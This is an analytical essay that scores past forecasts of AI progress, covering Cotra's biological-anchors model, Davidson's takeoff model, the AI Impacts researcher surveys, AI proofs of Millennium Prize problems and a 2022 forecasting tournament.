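Suppose a brain-sized network performs 10^16 operations a second and has to learn from 10^13 examples. It must run for 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, on each example before it is clear whether it did well. Training it takes 10^16 × 10^13 × 10^6 = 10^35 operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The computation available for training therefore has to grow by a factor of 10^12.

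If the physical computation in the largest training run doubles every year and algorithms become 1.25 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The wait is then 12/0.398, or about 30 years, which gives a date of 2050.

That is close to Cotra's median, although growth in her model isn't constant. She expected spending to rise quickly at first, because it started low, and then slow once companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on training.

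### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would only need to automate most AI research. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated AI developers made that work ten times faster, it would take one year. Such systems also wouldn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, so they could train on tasks with quicker feedback. In the round-number version, cutting the feedback time from twelve days to three hours brings the date forward by five years.

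This makes the two medians harder to compare, because they are dates for different events. Cotra attributed most of the changes to further thought and conversation rather than to news.

One discovery pushed her toward a later date. Her report had assumed that the data needed to train a network grows with the 0.8 power of the network's size, but the 2022 finding on balancing data and model size implied that it grows in direct proportion. A network a thousand times larger than an existing one would therefore need four times as much data as she had assumed, which adds about a year and a half in the round-number version. Some readers found this perverse, since the discovery had made training more efficient. Both sides were reasoning correctly from different premises. She assumed that the brain fixes the size of the network, so more data means more compute, while these readers assumed a fixed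 level of performance, which a smaller network can now reach.

Other readers questioned why the new forecast implies a hazard rate of about 6.6% a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 2.2% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't last, so the chance per year should fall when it ended. One reader accepted this but pointed out that she would have to be very sure the boom would end around 2040.

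### Davidson's version of 2023

Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in his 2023 model of how quickly AI might take over economic tasks. AI that can do part of the research speeds up work on chips and algorithms, and its success attracts more investment. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20% of tasks would need 100 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 1%, and that AI able to automate all of them would need 10,000 times as much as that. According to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the model found that going from 20% to all tasks would take about three years.

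According to Alexander, the addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The interactive version of the model gave about 2040 for full automation. A task counts as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI after no more than a year of adjustments, so this date is also for when AI could do the work, not when organisations would use it. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* expresses doubt that developers would have good enough data, or that more computation would produce abstract reasoning.

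### What the 2025 audit found

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. The table gives rounded growth rates and a pace ratio for each input. Because growth compounds, the pace ratio is the logarithm of the measured growth divided by the logarithm of the forecast growth.

| Input | Growth a year in Davidson's model | Measured growth a year | Pace ratio |
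|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | About 2 times | About 4 times | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.25 times | About 3 times | 4.9 |
| Effective compute | About 2.5 times | About 12 times | 2.7 |

With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model gave late 2034 for full automation instead of 2040. Crox also judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would need 2 × 10^32 effective operations instead of Davidson's 10^36. The lower requirement alone gave 2032, and combining it with the measured growth rates gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios, he settled on about 2030.

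Epoch's numbers account for only about half of the shift to 2030, though Alexander writes that putting them into the model produces that date. The rest depends on the 2.5%, which Crox describes as the more debatable change and thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

Alexander applied the audit to Cotra's report in February 2026. He found that she and Davidson had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but had ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their serious mistake was to assume algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%.

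Alexander puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year and the actual growth at 10.7, while Crox puts them at 2.5 and 12. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in Alexander's figures but only a little over half in Crox's. Both find that effective compute grew faster than expected and that algorithms were the largest part of the error.

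### Why the estimate for algorithms was too low

Cotra said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year.

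She then assumed slower progress than this. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Such a system might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of the adjustment.

In the round-number version, using the study's unadjusted rate of 1.7 times a year moves the date from 2050 to 2043, and using the measured rate of 3 times moves it to 2035. About half of the error from algorithms therefore comes from Cotra's caution, and the other half comes from the evidence she had. Alexander explains the second half by arguing that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while progress on hard tasks can be ten times as fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage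 grows with scale, which also suggests that the study's rate was too low, since a study of small image classifiers would miss such gains.

Better evidence was already circulating in 2022. A reader of Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, because they had heard that newer data suggested one year. That correction alone would have moved the round-number date to 2040.

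The measured figure is also uncertain. Crox warns that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical computation, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain between 2012 and 2023 average a factor of only about 2.1 a year. But even that rate gives 2039, so the conclusion that Cotra's figure was too low doesn't depend on the highest estimate.

### How a yearly error compounds

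An error in the need shifts the date once. If the true need is ten times larger than the estimate, the wait at 2.5 times a year grows by two and a half years. An error in the growth rate repeats every year:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute a year | Wait for a 10^12-fold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2.5 times | 30 years | 2050 |
| Slightly faster growth | 3 times | 25 years | 2045 |
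| Measured physical computation only | 5 times | 17 years | 2037 |
| Measured algorithms only | 6 times | 15 years | 2035 |
| Both measured rates | 12 times | 11 years | 2031 |

A forecast that uses an annual growth factor of 2.5 when the true one is 3 will understate effective compute by a factor of 1.4 after two years, 6 after ten and 237 after thirty. A near-term forecaster might not notice the mistake, but it makes the long-range date five years too late. The actual error was much larger, a factor of about 2,500 after only five years.

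The choice of feedback time seems to matter more than Alexander suggests when he argues that it makes little difference against twelve orders of magnitude. If one second of feedback were enough, instead of twelve days, the compute requirement would fall by six of those orders and the forecast date would move from 2050 to 2035. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the same change moves the date by less than six years, so the biological comparison matters less when compute grows faster.

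### Scoring the forecast before 2050

Ordinary scoring gives almost no information this early. Cotra's 2020 model put the chance of transformative AI by 2028 at about 5%, so its Brier score at the end of 2026 is below 0.003. Her 2022 revision gave about 10% by 2026 and scores 0.01. The older forecast scores better only because its dates are later, and for the same reason it will keep scoring better until transformative AI arrives.

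A grader can score the inputs much sooner, by measuring the actual value of each growth rate the forecaster assumed and putting it into the model. The resulting shift in the forecast date is a provisional estimate of the error. Crox's audit did this five years after Cotra's report and two years after Davidson's.

Part of the shift remains even if the recent pace doesn't last. Suppose effective compute grew 12 times a year from 2020 to 2025 and then returned to growing 2.5 times a year. Those five years would have covered 5.4 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and the date would be about 2042 instead of 2050. Some slowdown is likely, since Crox estimates that physical computation can keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when spending would approach a trillion dollars.

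This method checks the model's inputs but doesn't test anything else. If Cotra underestimated both the compute needed and its growth, the errors would offset each other, and a date in the 2050s could still turn out right. Intermediate milestones help to test the rest of the model. Davidson's original settings imply that AI could automate 20% of tasks in about 2036, while Crox's imply 2026. Crox's most aggressive scenario has AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026. That scenario looks wrong, since METR found in October that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted human researchers.

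### A paradigm that held, and a date that did not

Cotra assumed that developers would keep improving deep learning by scaling it up. So far they have, with the same approach and architecture as in 2020. Yet her median now looks about twenty years too late, because she misjudged the rate of progress within that paradigm. Only six of the thirty years have passed, so the assumption about scaling could still prove wrong.

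Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole framework in 2021. He did not trust the biological comparisons, and he expected a change of paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as someone in 1900 could not have predicted when aeroplanes would work by extrapolating from earlier machines. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report does not make. The report allows for transformative AI to arrive by a different path, and Karnofsky treated its estimates as one input in a broader judgement about dates.

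Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and the evidence now favors an earlier date than hers. He argued that researchers would find new paradigms, but that has little to do with why her date looks too late. Alexander sees no new paradigm since 2020. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, and counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

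This dispute is partly about levels, since reasoning models changed only the training method. They do show a gap in Cotra's model, which counts the computation used to train a system but not the extra computation it uses to answer. But the jump that came with them equaled only about four months of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even with faster progress since 2024, reasoning models can't explain most of a twenty-year error that was already visible in the growth of algorithms and computing power.

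The 2026 critique's argument against the averaging is stronger. Rough estimates work when each guess is within a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, and the product of five such guesses will typically be off by a factor of less than five. But one guess with no connection to reality ruins the result, and averaging it with others hides the problem. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary comparison, and it is hard to see why their nervous systems should bear on how much computation it takes to train an AI. Alexander replies that the extreme comparisons cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date, which supports the date but gives no reason to include the other comparisons.

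Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who found a subtler fault. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but Cotra treated the result as a measurement of 2020 and projected progress from there. Starting from the same estimate in 2000 would have allowed twenty more years of algorithmic progress, which makes the forecast date about five years earlier in the round-number version.

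Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI.

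## Surveys of AI researchers and the mathematics milestone

Cotra derived her date from a model of computing power. The research group AI Impacts instead asks many researchers for dates and combines their answers. It has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, with mostly the same questions, so the results show how researchers' expectations have changed. Events have already settled some of the forecasts.

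### Who answered, and how

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published in leading machine-learning venues. In 2022 it drew on two conferences, and about 700 people answered. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it expanded to six venues, offered each participant $50 and received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those it reached. The response rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 round, which produced 1,580 usable responses according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

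Respondents give three points on a probability curve instead of a single date. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, with 50 replacing 40 for some questions. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's 50% date.

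For the main question, respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to consider only whether such machines were feasible, and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
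| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues to the survey had no notable effect on opinion, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain the shift.

The 13-year shift in the median corresponds to a rise of about six to ten percentage points in the probability by 2060. The 2022 survey gave a 50% chance by that year. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 but does not reach 80% until 2110, and interpolating between those points gives a chance of about 56% to 60% by 2060. The median moved so far because the curve is nearly flat in that region. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less, by one year on average. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later.

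All three revisions moved the main date earlier. If forecasters make full use of what they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that researchers have been adjusting too slowly.

### How much depends on the analysis

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculates the 2023 results in several ways and finds that the choice of curve matters little. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The worst errors were always at the 10% or 90% point, never at 50%. When Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that match every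 point exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

The method of combining people's curves matters more. Suppose three experts give an event a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of happening by some year. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts uses the mean, so a confident minority can raise the combined curve in its early years. Averaging years instead of probabilities would give useless results. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance gave a median wait of 20 years but a mean of 1,310, because some entered enormous numbers.

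Another choice is whether to merge the question about tasks with the one about occupations. Machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, yet the median dates for the two questions were 69 years apart in 2023 and still 56 years apart in December 2024. Adamczewski found evidence that others had quoted the earlier date, the one for tasks, far more widely.

Merging the two questions and taking medians moves the 2023 survey's date from 2047 to 2073. Reasonable choices of method can therefore move the date by 26 years, twice as far as it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But 2073 is not a correction, because Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence that medians are. Individual answers differed even more, with the middle half of the experts giving automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance.

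The form of the question also affects the date. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 years in the 2022 survey, so the wording does not explain the shift between the surveys. The surveys are more reliable for tracking how opinion changed than for predicting a particular date.

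### Scoring the task forecasts

The specific tasks are easier to grade. Levermore checked the 2016 survey and found that the experts had judged the overall pace of progress about right. The 2023 survey can only be graded provisionally so far. The table includes the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and three that they gave at least a 50% chance of being achieved by 2028.

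| Task for AI | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | By 2028 | Probably reached |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | By 2028 | Probably reached |
| Write a song that passes for a popular musician's new one | By 2028 | Unsettled |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unsettled |
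| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 2035 | Unsettled |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not reached |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Unsettled |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Reached in 2026, 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached in 2026, 24 years early |

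Several of these verdicts are judgement calls. The two programming tasks count as probably reached because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026. The milestone for machine-learning papers is harder to judge, since the survey does not define "high-quality" and AI at Anthropic still mostly assisted human researchers in October.

Only events that came early can settle a long-range forecast this soon, so it is fairer to ask how many of the six long-range tasks the respondents expected to be done by now than to focus on the two mathematics tasks that stand out. If an event has a constant hazard rate and a median wait of m years, its chance of happening within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). For the survey's main forecast, which has a median of 24 years, this formula gives an 11% chance within four years, close to the respondents' 10%.

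In the researchers' forecasts, each of the six tasks has an 8% to 17% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026, so the expected number achieved is 0.7. At least two have already been achieved. If the tasks were independent, there would be about a 16% chance of two or more, but the two mathematics tasks depend on much the same ability, so they are more likely to be achieved together. This is weak evidence that researchers were too cautious in general, and much stronger evidence that they misjudged mathematics.

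### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. The AI Impacts surveys use these Millennium Prize problems as an example in their mathematics task, which in 2023 was to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics".

The 2023 respondents expected a wait of 27 years, until about 2050. In December 2024 the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The date for this task therefore moved roughly four years later, while the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved five years earlier. Some of this may be noise, since only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023. The two December 2024 dates are also hard to reconcile, because machines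 would outperform people at every task twelve years before a machine solves such a problem. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since people had not solved these problems either.

Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The proof shows that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations fail, in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

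On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker cannot detect that the wrong theorem has been stated.

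The date on which the milestone counts as reached depends on the criterion. The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year. OpenAI solved such a problem in September 2026, so on a literal reading the task became feasible in about September 2025, nine months after the last survey. The public demonstration came a year later. The Clay Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, so a question about the prize would stay open until at least late 2028. The 2054 forecast was about a quarter of a century too late by any of these criteria.

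Some criteria also depend on how much of the work AI did. OpenAI's agents worked largely by themselves, whereas Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann project and Claude took over more of the mathematics as the project went on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 specialists a broader question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Both results meet that criterion. The specialists' median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040.

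Scored at the end of 2026, the panel does only slightly better than the survey respondents, although its forecast looks far more accurate. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies roughly an 8% chance by the end of 2026, and the survey's median of 2054 implies about 5%. The Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.91, both very poor. Forecasts with medians more than fifteen years apart can give almost the same probability for the next two years.

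### Why so few expected it

Todd, who had given the milestone a 7% chance by December 2027, attributes the mistake to thinking that new insight might be a much bigger step than solving hard problems with known answers. Models were improving quickly on problems of that kind, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark and the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who sets a test question knows that a solution exists and roughly how long it is, while an open problem may need ideas that nobody has had.

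Many mathematicians agreed, particularly about the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent, said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

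The gap was clearly smaller than they thought, and one likely reason is that a computer can check a new proof. The lack of a known answer then matters less than it would in philosophy, for example, because a model can try many approaches and check which steps are valid. Reinforcement learning also works well on tasks that can be checked this way.

Forecasters may also have underestimated how much a company would spend on one problem. OpenAI started with about 100 agents, scaled up to as many as 10,000, and ran them for about 88 hours. One of its researchers estimated that this cost roughly 1,000 times as much as the company's earlier mathematical results. Anyone who extrapolated from a single model answering a test question would not have accounted for that increase.

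The problems may have been easier than their reputation suggested. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people were also close to a solution, and part of the forecasting error came from misjudging the mathematics rather than AI.

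New insight may still be a separate ability that these proofs did not need. No one, including Alpöge, fully understands the Riemann proof yet, so mathematicians can't say how much of it is a new idea and how much is an enormous combination of known techniques. If insight is a separate ability, that would matter for forecasts about sciences where a computer cannot check the result. The forecast about Millennium problems was still wrong, because it concerned only whether they would be solved.

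Forecasts over much shorter periods failed too, so the long horizon was not the main problem. OpenAI set its model to work on all six open problems on 1 September, four days before it solved Navier–Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The survey's shortage of researchers from leading companies can't fully explain its error, because people with access to the best model were also surprised.

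After that result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Because one was solved, their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. They had some warning, because on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. The 10% forecast was still not absurd, since OpenAI's model had tried all six open problems in September and solved one, and four of the original seven remain open.

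According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about this, but Todd reports no probability from either of them, so neither can be given a Brier score. Schmidt's success is also weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because many people make bold predictions about AI, and writers looking back after a surprise naturally pick out the ones that came true.

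## The 2022 forecasting tournament, scored in 2025

Choosing the questions and forecasters in advance tests skill more fairly than picking out successful predictions afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. ChatGPT came out about a month after the tournament ended, and the first reasoning models followed in 2024.

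Some participants were experts on one of the threats. The others were superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about outcomes under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more away. Participants worked in teams and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

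The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would combine into agreed estimates (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*). But after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI.

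### The contest of 2021

The tournament's forecasters had a recent warning about AI from a smaller contest. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, a test of problems from mathematics contests, organised it in August 2021 with Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the more distant dates.

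The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, the crowd expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. The crowd had given very little probability to results that high on either benchmark. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the program.

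Google's Minerva alone caused the miss on MATH. Its result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The crowd had expected a score just over 50% in June 2025, almost four years after the contest began. Minerva reached that level in under eleven months, a pace ratio of more than 4.

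Minerva was a large transformer with extra training on mathematical text, so the crowd, like Cotra, misjudged how fast AI would progress without a change of paradigm.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The score had already reached 50.3%, which was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, recalled predicting 30% by July 2025 and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

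Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Two questions are too few to establish that Steinhardt is a skilled forecaster, but they show that the next year was still predictable after Minerva.

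### What the tournament expected of AI

The superforecasters did not anticipate Minerva, which appeared during the tournament's first round. In that round they gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time. By the final round, participants were citing Steinhardt's contest in their explanations, and one wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress."

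They underestimated it anyway. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
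| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' figures for the three benchmarks are not bad individually. If they are read as the chance of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster would see a result in the top quarter of their range one time in four. It is more of a problem that all four results were higher than expected. These surprises were not independent, though, because improvements in the same language models raised all four scores. The superforecasters' figures are harder to excuse, since three of the four are below 10%.

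Reasoning models can't explain the whole error. The MATH record passed the superforecasters' first-round limit of 55% by June 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1. GPT-4 had also set the MMLU record by then, without any new architecture.

Part of the error also arose because forecasters without inside access had to guess what laboratories had already built, as well as what they would build next. One participant said in a comment on Steinhardt's second review that they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

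### The Olympiad forecasts

The Olympiad result did depend on reasoning models. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters' Brier score for this event is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Their logarithmic scores, −3.8 and −2.5, separate them more clearly.

In early 2022, two people outside the tournament forecast the same milestone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. According to the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano started below 4% and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs.

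They also agreed in advance how much the result should count. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it did not. A bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. These amounts follow from the ratios of their probabilities, which were 16% to 8% for a gold medal (a ratio of 2) and 84% to 92% against one (a ratio of 1.1 in Christiano's favor). The same rule applied to the tournament would multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by 3.7.

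It would be rash to make such a large change because of one event. Christiano thought it reasonable to update less, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully. The date of the medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a less favourable set of problems, AI might not have won the medal until 2026, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would then have scored better.

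People following events closely were still unsure shortly before OpenAI's announcement. By then, a public prediction market on the medal had fallen from around 85% to about 40%. Yet a delay of a year would not have made AI progress look slow, because a specialised Google system had already solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad (Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*).

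### Too optimistic about climate technology

The tournament's forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green technology to advance faster than it did:

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

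The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 60 and 32. In this tournament, then, the tendency to underestimate progress was specific to AI, and raising every technology forecast to correct for it would have made the climate forecasts worse.

In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understood their subject better, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field and AI happened to move fast.

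The two sets of questions also measured different kinds of change. A laboratory can set a benchmark record with one model, while large-scale carbon capture requires companies to finance, build and run plants. The contrast may therefore be partly between reaching a capability milestone and deploying a technology in industry. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores could still have overestimated how quickly it would change jobs or industries.

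### Why simple rules beat individuals

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple forecasts of "no change" or "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the kinds of questions that had resolved. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, where "no change" is hard to beat. Others concerned quantities that move slowly, where extending the trend works well and a forecaster's adjustments can easily add error.

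The forecasters had some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The success of the two rules across all 38 questions does not make them good guides to AI breakthroughs. "No change" gave the Olympiad medal a probability of zero, the worst possible forecast for a medal that was won. A rule can have the best average score over a mixed set of questions and still fail on the few that involve a sudden advance, which may matter most to forecast users.

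Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. The median showed weak evidence of beating "no change" but did not beat trend extrapolation. The reason crowds help is easiest to see with the mean, for which there is an exact relationship:

average Brier score of individuals = Brier score of their mean forecast + variance of their forecasts

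Suppose three people give an event a 10%, 20% and 60% chance, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.137. The mean forecast, 30%, scores 0.090. The improvement of 0.047 equals the variance of the three forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had happened.

The median has no such guarantee. In the example, the median is 20%, which scores 0.040 if the event doesn't happen, better than the mean. If the event does happen, the median scores 0.640, worse than the average individual's 0.537. Medians therefore do badly when a minority correctly predicts a surprise, but particularly well when most people correctly expect nothing dramatic, as they did on many of the tournament's questions.

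Neither method removes an error that most of the group shares. On AI, participants were mostly wrong in the same direction, so adding more people with similar views would have made the forecast more stable but not much more accurate.

### Do good short records justify trust in long forecasts?

Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2100, but forecasters can be compared on nearer questions. Sarma and colleagues note that a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, showed between 2011 and 2015 that tracking accuracy can identify people who substantially outperform baselines. The designers of the 2022 tournament wanted to know whether one side in the dispute over existential risk was more accurate on nearer questions.

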